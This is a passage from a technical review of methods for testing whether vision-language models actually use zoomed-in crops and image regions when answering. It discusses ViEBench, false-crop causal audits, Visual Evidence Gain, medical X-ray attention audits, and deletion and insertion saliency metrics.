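Li and colleagues built ViEBench for the first of these checks. It has 200 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution pictures of streets, shops, industry and daily life. Half are perception questions about a visible detail, and half are reasoning questions that also need background knowledge and several steps. Annotators drew a box around the smallest region needed for each answer. The boxes cover an average of 0.32% of the image for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions, which was meant to force models to zoom. But without a crop tool, InternVL3-8B still got 75% of the perception questions right, and o3 got 69% of the reasoning questions right.

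For a crop $C$ and an evidence box $E$, the score is the intersection over area (IoA):

$$\text{IoA} = \max\left(\frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|},\; \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C|}\right)$$

The first ratio is the share of the evidence that the crop covers, and the second is the share of the crop that lies on the evidence. A crop counts as grounded if the larger of the two is above 0.5. These are the results on the reasoning questions:

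| Model | Accuracy | Right answer, crop on evidence | Wrong answer, crop on evidence | Right answer, crop elsewhere | Both wrong | Runs with a crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 56% | 13% | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71% | 57% | 10% | 15% | 18% | 92% |
| Thyme | 69% | 29% | 0% | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| DeepEyes | 60% | 27% | 13% | 33% | 27% | 100% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 59% | 40% | 23% | 23% | 15% | 80% |
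| Mini-o3 | 58% | 47% | 28% | 11% | 14% | 97% |

Mini-o3 cropped to the evidence more often than any other model but had the lowest accuracy. It did so 78% of the time on perception questions, as often as on reasoning questions, and answered 73% of the perception questions correctly. Its difficulty with the reasoning questions was therefore in interpreting the evidence. DeepEyes gave more correct answers when its crop missed the evidence than when its crop was on it.

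### Thyme's seven crops

Thyme seems to have the worst result, with 57% of its runs correct but ungrounded. But its two columns of correct answers add up to 86%, while its accuracy is 69%.

The likely reason is that the four outcomes include only runs with a crop, while the accuracy also includes runs without one. Thyme cropped on 7 of the 100 reasoning questions, and its percentages match 2, 0, 4 and 1 out of 7. On the perception questions it cropped 16 times, and the percentages (38%, 0%, 44% and 19%) match 6, 0, 7 and 3 out of 16. Li and colleagues don't state how they scored runs without a crop.

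If so, the 57% represents four runs, and its 95% confidence interval would extend from about 18% to 90%. That is too little data to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that Thyme's tool calls often result in redundant cropping. Over all 100 questions, Thyme answered correctly twice with a crop on the evidence, four times with a crop elsewhere and 63 times with no crop.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite rule for one of its scores, which divides the number of correct answers with a good crop by the total number of questions. Thyme scored 7.0% on the 191 questions of V\*, although it answered 82.7% of them correctly. This rule treats a model that read the answer from the whole image the same as one that cropped the wrong place. Runs without a crop should have their own column, as in one of the paper's charts. The evaluator can test those runs by masking or editing the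 image.

### A crop of the whole image gets full marks

Taking the larger of the two ratios has odd consequences. Suppose the photograph measures 4,000 × 3,000 pixels and the fielder's glove fills a box of 100 × 100:

| Crop | Share of the evidence covered | Share of the crop on the evidence | IoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 100% | 0.08% | 1.00 |
| 600 × 600, showing the fielder and his glove | 100% | 2.8% | 1.00 |
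| 20 × 20, a scrap of leather inside the glove | 4% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 100 × 100, but 60 pixels too far to the right | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |

Li and colleagues wanted to accept both tight and generous crops, and the second crop in the table deserves its full marks because it shows whose glove it is. But a request for the whole photograph gets the same score and gives no evidence of where the model looked. Large crops also succeed more often by luck, because a randomly placed crop contains a small target with a probability roughly equal to the share of the image the crop covers.

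Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, rewarded a model when another VLM could answer the question from the first model's crops alone. The rewarded model learned to request the whole image about twice per question. On ViEBench, those crops would have counted as 100% grounded. When Liu and colleagues also rewarded smaller crops, the cropped area on V\* fell to about 4% of the image.

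A better rule would require the crop to cover most of the evidence and stay under a maximum size. The evaluator should also report the typical crop size and the score that randomly placed crops of the same sizes would get. If a model crops one of its earlier crops, the evaluator has to convert the coordinates back to the original image. A rule that passes a run when any of its crops hits the evidence also favors models that crop many times.

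Another model can judge the crops when there are no evidence boxes. Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything that the question mentioned. A run passed if any of its crops did. On V\*, 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's came from runs that passed. The standard is lenient. If the question were "Is the glove to the left of the bat?", a crop of the bat would be enough to pass. Their own model, CodeV, did best on this test, but its training had rewarded it for passing a similar check by Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

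Liu and colleagues used a stricter test, which required GPT-4o to answer the question correctly from the crops alone. It did so for 59% of DeepEyes's runs on V\* and 41% of Pixel Reasoner's. People who judged the same runs agreed with these verdicts 91% of the time.

### Giving the model false crops

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether crops affect the answer. They ran a causal audit of six open-weight models, intervening at three levels: the tool as a whole, all the crops in a run, and one crop at a time.

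The first level of the test removed the tool and changed the system prompt to match. Across five benchmarks, the tool's effect ranged from a gain of 21.3 points, for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe, to a loss of 3.7 points, for Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite. A gain at this level doesn't show that the crops' content helped, because the prompt changed too.

At the second level, the model requested crops as usual but always received a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same photograph. A run that reached the limit of 12 calls without an answer counted as wrong. These are the results on V\*:

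| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Runs with random crops that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The false crops made no real difference to DeepEyes. On a question about what a glove was made of, DeepEyes received pure noise instead of the crop, but still described the glove's smooth texture and answered "rubber". Mini-o3, given a random crop for the same question, wrote that it had missed the glove, then tried a different box.

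A model should try again after a bad crop, but here every later crop was also false. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 to 9.1 calls per question, and most of its runs ended without an answer. Its drop to 23.6% therefore combines the effects of losing the evidence and running out of calls.

Wang and colleagues added a control to separate the two. When a model reached the limit, they told it to answer without making more calls. Accuracy with random crops rose to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 36.6% for Mini-o3. So running out of calls explains most of the drop for the two Qwen models, but only a small part of it for Mini-o3.

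Wang and colleagues conclude that the rest of the drop is consistent with a loss of useful evidence, though they allow that other reactions may contribute. Results without the tool suggest that these other reactions account for most of it. If false crops only withheld evidence, accuracy should fall to about the level the model reaches with no crops at all, which is 84.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Instead, it fell 11 points below that level, and Mini-o3 fell 46 points below its own accuracy without the tool. A long series of misleading crops evidently does harm of its own, so the test shows that these models respond to a crop's content but overstates how much their usual answers depend on it.

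The score also depends on the kind of false crop. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black crops, twice its score with random ones. In one example, it treated the black crop as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph.

An evaluator who controls the tool that returns the crops can run the tests at these two levels on a closed model. The third level also requires the model's token probabilities.

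### Visual Evidence Gain

At the third level, Wang and colleagues pause the run just before a call, add the marker that opens the final answer, and read the probability of each option. They then calculate the gap between the correct option and the strongest wrong one:

$$g = p(\text{correct}) - \max_{\text{wrong}} p(\text{wrong})$$

They do the same after the real crop and after a random crop, with the preceding text and the request unchanged. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two changes:

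$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{random}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

Suppose the model is choosing among several colours for the fielder's glove:

| | "Brown" (correct) | "Black" (strongest wrong option) | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| After a random crop | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
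| After the real crop | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | +0.65 |

The VEG is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. Without the random crop, the evaluator would have attributed the full 0.65 to the glove's pixels, although 0.15 of it came from requesting and receiving a crop, regardless of what the crop showed.

Nearly all of DeepEyes's gain also appeared when the crop was random. On V\*, its gap grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, for a VEG of 0.05. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap grew by 0.20 after a real crop and not at all after a random one. Mini-o3's VEG was 0.06.

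These averages include many calls that could not have helped. The gap was already above 0.95 before 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls. On the remaining calls, its VEG averaged 0.55, compared with 0.10 for DeepEyes and 0.08 for Mini-o3. DeepEyes's similar score to Mini-o3's is a little surprising, because Wang and colleagues describe DeepEyes's calls as "structurally inactive". But among first calls with room for improvement, 74% of DeepEyes's had almost no effect (less than 0.01 either way), compared with 17% of Mini-o3's. So DeepEyes does seem to use a few of its crops.

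VEG measures whether a crop helped, but a crop can also affect the answer by making it worse. In the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, VEG averaged −0.20, meaning that the real crops had, on average, pushed the model away from the correct answer. An evaluator interested in dependence should therefore also report the average absolute effect. Because the method measures the answer immediately after the crop, it misses any effect that appears only after the model has reasoned about the crop.

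Wang and colleagues also use VEG to classify whole runs. A run is "calibrated" if the model was not already nearly certain of the correct answer, at least one crop had a VEG of 0.01 or more, and the model stopped in good time. On V\*, 45% of Mini-o3's runs were calibrated, compared with 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 8% of DeepEyes's. Calibrated runs account for most of the accuracy the tool added, so Wang and colleagues call the tool's general usefulness an illusion.

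The size of the calibrated group is informative, but the gains are concentrated there partly by definition. VEG is calculated from the correct answer, so a run counts as calibrated only if a crop made that answer more likely. A model that is already 97% sure and zooms in to check is not necessarily misusing the tool.

### False crops and false reasoning

Liu and colleagues compared the effect of a crop with the effect of the reasoning around it. In one condition, they kept the text of the trace and replaced each crop with one from a different place. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the text. These are the changes in accuracy on V\*, for runs that included a crop:

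| Model | False crop | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.0 points | −13.1 points |
| Pixel Reasoner | −1.6 points | −8.2 points |
| Liu and colleagues' model, rewarded for sufficient and small crops | −3.7 points | −17.8 points |

The false crops had a statistically significant effect only on the third model. Liu and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces and rely on the text.

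The small effect of the crops agrees with the causal audit, but the comparison with text isn't fair. GPT-4o was instructed to make the text support a particular wrong option, for example by writing that the glove is black. The false crop only shows something else, such as a patch of grass, and the model can still go back to the whole photograph. A matching test would return a crop with the glove recoloured black.

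The model's written reasoning can also contain the answer before the crop is returned. Wang and colleagues looked at runs in which the model called the tool even though no crop helped or the model was already nearly certain. In about 58% of these runs, the model committed to its final answer in its reasoning before the call, compared with about 28% of the calibrated runs.

### What the model writes about a crop

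An unchanged answer after a false crop can mean that the model believed the crop, or that it recognised the crop as useless and answered from the whole image. The next piece of reasoning helps to tell these apart. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced the first crop in each run on V\* with either a crop centred on the target or a random crop without it. Another model then judged whether the reasoning claimed that the target was visible:

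| Model | Claimed to see a target that was absent | Denied seeing a target that was present |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (Zhao and colleagues' own model) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes's output said the target was visible almost every time, so its stable accuracy with false crops did not come from detecting them. But CodeV's output said that most clearly visible targets were not visible, though it often still answered correctly after zooming in again.

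CodeV's result complicates Hou and colleagues' evidence that the model relies on its crops. When they replaced the crops with random ones, CodeV's reasoning changed in 83% of runs and its next action in 45%, compared with 5% and 0.5% for DeepEyes. Only 9% of CodeV's final answers changed. If CodeV usually denies seeing the target whether or not the crop shows it, the changes in reasoning and action may have little to do with the target. Some may also be random variation between runs.

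### How the two kinds of test compare

Five models took both ViEBench and the causal audit:

| Model | Crops on the evidence (ViEBench, perception) | Change in accuracy with random crops (V\*) | Calls per question (V\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 38% (of 16 runs) | −1.0 points | 0.1 |
| DeepEyes | 44% | +0.5 points | 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 65% | −2.1 points | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% | −60.7 points | 1.1 |
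| Mini-o3 | 78% | −64.2 points | 2.1 |

The models whose crops missed the evidence most often were also little affected by false crops. We would expect both results if these models don't need their crops. But the two columns come from different questions and cover only five models.

Thyme shouldn't count towards the pattern, because it made only about one call for every ten questions on V\*, so false crops could rarely have changed its answers. DeepEyes is therefore the only clear case of a model that crops regularly, often misses the relevant region, and does equally well with false crops.

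A model can crop the right part of the image without relying much on the crop for its answer. On ViEBench, Pixel Reasoner put its crops on the evidence nearly as often as Qwen3-VL-8B did, but false crops lowered its score by only 2 points. Grading it only on where it crops would overestimate how much its answers depend on those crops.

Pixel Reasoner also does better than DeepEyes on ViEBench but worse when GPT-4o judges the crops on V\*. The questions differ, but crop size may explain part of the reversal. Liu and colleagues found that Pixel Reasoner's crops on V\* covered 9.9% of the image on average, compared with 0.7% for DeepEyes. A large crop gets a full IoA score if it contains the target, but a judge may be unable to make the target out.

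To avoid these problems, an evaluator should run both tests on the same questions and cross-tabulate the results. The most informative runs are those where the real crop covered the evidence. If the model gives the same answer in one of these runs when a false crop replaces the real one, it didn't need the real crop.

### Why a model might ignore its own crops

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A model that reads the crop and a model that ignores it get the same reward if both answer correctly, so the reward doesn't favor reading the crop. Hou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues argue similarly and add that some models also earned a bonus for calling the tool, whatever it returned. Wang and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis because testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

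Liu and colleagues' experiments come close to that. They trained copies of one model with different rewards and checked how often GPT-4o could answer V\* questions from the crops alone. The rate was 29% with rewards only for correct answers and format, 8% with Pixel Reasoner's reward scheme, which encourages tool use, and 76% with their own reward for small crops that contain enough to answer the question. The reward clearly affects where a model crops. It is less clear whether it affects how much the model uses the crop, because they didn't run the false-crop test on the first two copies, and false crops lowered the third copy's score by only 3.7 points.

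Later evidence from Zhao and colleagues points to the training questions as well. They repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model during it. Its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so it needed the crops less. Over the same period, the rate at which it reported absent targets as present rose from 52% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues propose that models learn to ignore crops when they can answer the training questions without zooming. They also note that rewarding CodeV for cropping the right region didn't teach it to recognise what was there.

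The researchers trained their own model, FaithTwI, on questions selected because a correct crop improved the current model's answers. They rewarded correct answers and format, with a bonus for answering without the tool when the model could. In 94.5% of crops, FaithTwI correctly recognised whether the target was present. A model trained on outcome rewards can therefore describe its crops accurately, which counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis.

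But question selection doesn't explain most of FaithTwI's success either. With both the selection and the bonus removed, recognition fell only to 91.9%, although this version still trained on questions written to require zooming. Without the supervised warm-up, in which the model imitated about 1,000 worked examples before reinforcement learning, recognition fell to 51.9%, and the model claimed to see absent targets 96% of the time, much like DeepEyes. In some of the worked examples, the first crop misses the target, and the model notices and tries again. But a warm-up isn't always enough, since Pixel Reasoner had one too and still claimed to see the target in more than half of the random crops.

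## What to conclude when the grounding measures disagree

Two tests of the same model can support opposite conclusions. For example, Pixel Reasoner's crops usually contained the evidence, but false crops barely lowered its accuracy. The evaluator then has to work out whether the tests measured different things or one of them went wrong.

### Three tests on the same medical models

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran three tests on VLMs that answer questions about whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding:

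1. On 637 X-rays from the PadChest collection, they took the hottest tenth of each attention map and measured its overlap with the radiologist's box. They repeated this with boxes that they had shifted, resized at random or moved far away.
2. On 643 samples from CheXlocalize, where radiologists outlined each finding pixel by pixel, they played the pointing game and measured the share of heat inside the outline.
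3. They divided each PadChest X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, filled one patch at a time with grey, and recorded how far the margin in favour of the model's answer fell: $\delta = m_{\text{visible}} - m_{\text{hidden}}$. The 256 values form a causal map, and they calculated its rank correlation with the attention map.

The tests covered three versions of MedGemma-4B, an open-weight medical VLM: the original, one with further training in five layers, and one with further training in all 34. They also included Qwen3-VL-8B and the radiology model LLaVA-RAD.

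The original MedGemma failed the box test. Its attention overlapped less with the real boxes (3.7%) than with the shifted ones (4.2%), the resized ones (4.8%) or the distant ones (5.2%).

The pointing game gave a more mixed result. The table shows four heatmaps for the version with five retrained layers, and one for a chest X-ray classifier that served as a control:

| Heatmap | Hit rate | Gain over shuffled maps | Share of heat inside the outline |
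|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 21.0% | +12.0 points | 18.9% |
| Gradient × attention | 39.7% | +17.1 points | 17.6% |
| Attention rollout | 0.3% | +0.2 points | 7.3% |
| Winsor-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM | 7.9% | −0.2 points | 9.9% |
| Grad-CAM on the classifier | 37.5% | +12.5 points | 20.9% |

The highest VLM hit rate was 51%. Qwen3-VL-8B never scored a hit, and LLaVA-RAD's hit rate was 0.2%. No VLM heatmap had more than 22% of its heat inside the outlines.

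The third test produced mostly negative correlations:

| Model | Correlation of attention with the causal map | Causal map inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.10 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers retrained | −0.05 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.17 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.12 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.14 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

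An evaluator who looked only at attention inside the boxes would rank Qwen3-VL-8B first. By the causal map, it comes behind all three versions of MedGemma, whose answers depended on the marked region more than their attention suggested. (Qwen3-VL-8B's maps used a coarser 8 × 8 grid, so the comparison between models is rough.)

The negative sign may not mean much, because on a second set of X-rays, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The correlation was weak on both sets, which is the more secure finding. A patch's rank on the attention map therefore shows very little about the effect of hiding that patch.

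### Why LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation means little

LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Hiding a patch could therefore shift its margin slightly but would almost never change its answer. A rank correlation ignores the size of these shifts. If every $\delta$ were a thousand times smaller, the patches would keep the same order and the correlation would still be +0.14. LLaVA-RAD's attention may even be a fair guide to the image's influence on its answers, but the image hardly influences them.

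Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite the 0.5% of its causal map that lies inside the box. This is weaker evidence because a share measures where the effect falls, not how large it is. The evaluator should report the average size of $\delta$, or the number of answers that change, alongside any correlation.

### Signed and absolute causal maps

The correlations above use the signed value of $\delta$, which is positive for a patch that supported the answer and negative for one that counted against it. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ignored the sign, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions became more negative, at −0.26, −0.20 and −0.25.

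Suppose a model answers "brown" to the glove question, and hiding each of four objects has these effects:

| Object | Attention | Signed effect $\delta$ | Absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielder's glove (brown) | 40% | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fielder's black shoes | 30% | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cap | 20% | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between attention and the absolute effects is 1, because the two columns have the same order. With the signed effects it is 0.4, because the shoes drop from second place to last. The shoes did influence the model, but towards "black".

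Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether part of the image supported or opposed the answer, and it is fairer to compare them with the absolute map. The signed map suits a heatmap meant to show what favoured the answer, such as Grad-CAM. In this audit, attention does poorly against the signed map and worse against the absolute map.

### What the classifier controls establish

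If every model fails a test, the test may be flawed. To check, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two classifiers trained on chest X-rays. Both classifiers' heatmaps scored better than shuffled maps on every measure that used the radiologists' outlines, so those measures can detect when a map highlights the location of the finding.

But the controls don't show that the VLM heatmaps are much worse. The classifier in the table had 21% of its heat inside the outlines, so the VLMs' maximum of 22% doesn't by itself show that they failed. The classifier also gained less over shuffled maps in the pointing game than MedGemma's gradient × attention map did.

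The paper doesn't report the correlation between heatmap and causal map for either classifier, so the audit's central finding has no positive control, and readers can't easily tell what a good map would score. The closest comparison is the rank correlation of 0.254 that Selvaraju and colleagues found between Grad-CAM and the effect of hiding patches. This suggests an evaluator should expect a positive value, but not one near 1.

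### Removing whole objects

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, found a larger conflict with a method that removes objects instead of patches. Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS) works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the objects in a photograph, and SAM3 outlines each one.
2. An image generator removes one object at a time and fills in the background. People check that the object has gone.
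3. The VLM describes the original photograph five times and each edited one five times.
4. Another model turns every description into a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar vectors.

The score of an object $o$ is the average difference in meaning between the two sets of descriptions:

$$\text{CSS}(o) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j,\,k}\Big[1 - \cos\big(E(d_j),\, E(d'_k)\big)\Big]$$

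Here $d_j$ is a description of the original photograph, $d'_k$ is a description of the edited one, $E$ gives a description's vector, and the sum covers all 25 pairs. Two descriptions of the same photograph also differ a little, so an irrelevant object doesn't score zero. That matters less when the score is used to rank objects within one scene, as Wen and colleagues do.

They compared the rankings for Qwen3-VL-4B with three heatmaps, ranking the objects in each heatmap by their hottest point. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of object pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. $\tau$ was −0.34 for raw attention, −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for Attention-Guided CAM, which combines attention with gradients. At −0.34, attention puts about two-thirds of the pairs in the wrong order.

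Object size doesn't explain this. Large objects have more points, so their hottest point tends to be hotter, and they also tended to have higher CSS scores. Both effects should have raised $\tau$.

The way Wen and colleagues built the heatmaps may partly explain their result. Each word in a description has its own map, and they combined the maps by taking the highest value at each position. One word with a stray peak on the wall could therefore outweigh twenty words with moderate heat on the people. Averaging the maps, or using only the words that name objects, would show how much the result depends on this choice. The result also comes from descriptions, where every object may matter, so it may not apply to a question about a single object, such as a glove.

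### Restoring one token at a time

Causal tracing intervenes inside the network. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied it to vision encoders, starting with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They ran the model on the clean image and on a corrupted copy. In a third run they used the corrupted copy but replaced one token in one layer with its value from the clean run. The contribution of token $t$ in layer $l$ is the share of the lost score that this restores:

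$$\Gamma_{l,t} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the score falls from 0.30 to 0.10 with corruption and returns to 0.20 with one token restored, $\Gamma$ is 0.5.

The researchers then correlated $\Gamma$ with the IoU between the token's patch and the box around the object in the caption. The correlation was 0.06 for CLIP over 100 samples, and for six larger VLMs it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and the kind of corruption. They concluded that tokens with a strong effect often lie outside the target.

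IoU is a poor way to test whether an influential patch lies inside the object's box. A patch is usually much smaller than the object, so even a patch entirely inside the box has a low IoU. Kumar S and colleagues report a token with a $\Gamma$ of 0.72 and an IoU of only 0.049, but a patch entirely inside a box about 20 patches in size would have the same IoU. The share of the patch inside the box would be a better measure. Some other influential tokens in their example had no overlap with the box, so the finding may still hold with that measure.

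Causal tracing shows where in the network information was stored, which may differ from where it appeared in the image. The encoder mixes information across tokens, so restoring the token at the position of the grass may restore what the encoder had stored there about the glove. An evaluator who wants to know which pixels mattered has to change the pixels.

### Deletion and insertion

Researchers met an older form of this conflict when they compared heatmaps on image classifiers. Besides the pointing game, they used two scores that test a heatmap by changing the image:

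1. For deletion, hide the hottest pixels first and keep going until nothing is left, recording the probability of the original answer at each step.
2. For insertion, start from a blank or blurred image and restore the hottest pixels first.
3. Plot each set of probabilities and calculate the area under the curve.

If $p_{\text{hidden}}(s)$ is the probability with the hottest share $s$ of the pixels hidden, and $p_{\text{shown}}(s)$ is the probability with only that share visible, then

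$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p_{\text{hidden}}(s)\, ds, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 p_{\text{shown}}(s)\, ds$$

A good map should have low deletion and high insertion. With steps of a quarter, the calculation might look like this:

| Share of pixels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with that share hidden | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.275 |
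| Probability with that share shown | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.725 |

Grad-CAM does well on the pointing game. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), it hit the object in 86.6% of VOC photographs with the network VGG16, compared with 76.3% for plain gradients. The deletion test in the same paper favoured integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradients over a series of images from blank to complete. It beat Grad-CAM on all four networks, for example by 0.095 to 0.118 on VGG16. (The paper's pointing game left out integrated gradients, so plain gradients are the closest comparison.)

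Insertion reverses the order again. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, measured both scores on VGG19. Their own method, I-GOS, searches for a small mask that lowers the score as much as possible:

| Method | Resolution of the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 224 × 224 | 0.066 | 0.255 |
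| RISE | 224 × 224 | 0.108 | 0.514 |
| Grad-CAM | 14 × 14 | 0.153 | 0.594 |
| I-GOS | 224 × 224 | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| I-GOS | 14 × 14 | 0.121 | 0.639 |

The last two rows show how much the scores depend on resolution. I-GOS's deletion score rises by 0.087 when the map becomes coarser, which equals the gap between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Deleting scattered single pixels spoils an image faster than deleting large blocks, which leaves more of it intact. Blocks do better on insertion because they reveal recognisable pieces. But resolution can't explain integrated gradients' poor insertion score, which is half that of the other two maps at 224 × 224.

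*EvalAttAI* (2023) found a sharper reversal. Grad-CAM was the only method that did worse than random on deletion and the only one that did better than random on insertion.

Resolution affects the pointing game too. A common implementation counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value is inside the region. Coarse maps can have thousands of tied pixels, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that choosing one at random removed most of the advantage of two coarse methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. Before concluding that two measures disagree about a heatmap, the evaluator should average all the maps down to the same grid and rerun both measures.

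A map can also get a good deletion score by breaking the classifier. When Qi and colleagues removed the term that keeps I-GOS's masks smooth, its deletion score improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but its insertion score fell from 0.525 to 0.371. They therefore recommend judging the two scores together.

The raw areas also depend on the network's confidence. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. The resistant networks were much less confident (0.56 on average against 0.89, for ResNet-50). They did better on deletion and worse on insertion with every family of heatmap methods, as one would expect if all their curves were simply lower.

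*Saliency-R1* (2026) adapts the scores to VLMs in a way that reduces this problem. It uses the average log-likelihood $\ell$ of the model's own reply, rescaled so that the blank image gives 0 and the original gives 1:

$$\tilde\ell(x') = \frac{\ell(x') - \ell(\text{blank})}{\ell(\text{original}) - \ell(\text{blank})}$$

It reports the value after changing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. When a model answers a question from its prior, the reply is almost as likely with a blank image as with the real one, so the denominator is close to zero and the formula becomes unstable. Such questions need separate treatment.

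The medical audit also used insertion and deletion. On insertion, one classifier's heatmap scored 0.024 better than a random order, a small but statistically clear difference. The effects for the VLMs were no larger than 0.024 in either direction. This is consistent with poor VLM heatmaps, but the test can't separate good heatmaps from bad ones very well when its positive control, the classifier, shows such a small effect.

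### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Sometimes the measures only seem to disagree because they test different things. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (2026) found that the sharpness of the model's attention had almost no correlation with whether its answer was correct (0.001), yet hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8–11 points. These results are compatible because a map's sharpness is a different property from the importance of the patches it highlights. To check for this, the evaluator can run each test on the same questions and also ask the model to locate the object. If the model correctly locates a glove but still gives its old colour after the evaluator recolours it in the image, the good pointing score and the bad dependence score are both accurate.

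Grounding measures may disagree because they use different reference regions. One test may use a tight outline of the glove and another a box around the fielder. The audit found a possible example in CheXagent, a VLM specialised in chest X-rays. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the radiologist's box affected the margin by 0.57 more than hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that CheXagent is grounded only where the annotation style suits it, but the two sets also contain different X-rays and findings, which could also explain the gap. Having radiologists mark one set of X-rays in both styles, then scoring the same outputs against each, would isolate the effect of the annotation style.

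Redundant evidence can make every region look unimportant. An enlarged heart covers many patches in a 16 × 16 grid, and hiding one of them leaves plenty to see. This may have weakened the causal maps in the audit, and hiding the whole box would test it. Fel gives the example of a face, where covering one eye or the mouth has little effect but covering both has a large one. He uses Sobol indices, a tool from the study of complex systems, which hide many combinations of regions. The total index of region $i$ is the share of all the variation in the model's score $f$ that involves that region, alone or together with others:

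$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}\big[\text{Var}_i(f)\big]}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

Suppose an invoice shows the total at the top and at the bottom, and the model scores 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding either total alone doesn't change the score, so masking one region at a time gives both an importance of zero. If we instead hide each total independently half the time, the score is 1 in three cases out of four, which gives a variance of 3/16. The top total matters only when the bottom one is hidden. The score then has a variance of 1/4, and averaging this with the zero for the other half of the cases gives 1/8. The index for each total is therefore (1/8) ÷ (3/16), or two-thirds. With two regions, the calculation takes four versions of the image. With an 11 × 11 grid, it took almost 4,000 runs per image, so an evaluator with a large VLM should use a few whole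 objects as the regions.

If the heatmap is wrong about which regions the model relied on, hiding those regions will lower accuracy no more than hiding random regions of the same size. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) ran this check on a VLM with a component trained to select parts of the image. Accuracy on V\* was 83.8% with the full image, 77.7% with random regions hidden and 36.5% with the component's most attended regions hidden. So attention can identify regions that matter, at least in a model built to use attention to select them. An evaluator who finds no such difference for the heatmap's regions, but does find one for the marked evidence, can conclude that the heatmap is wrong.

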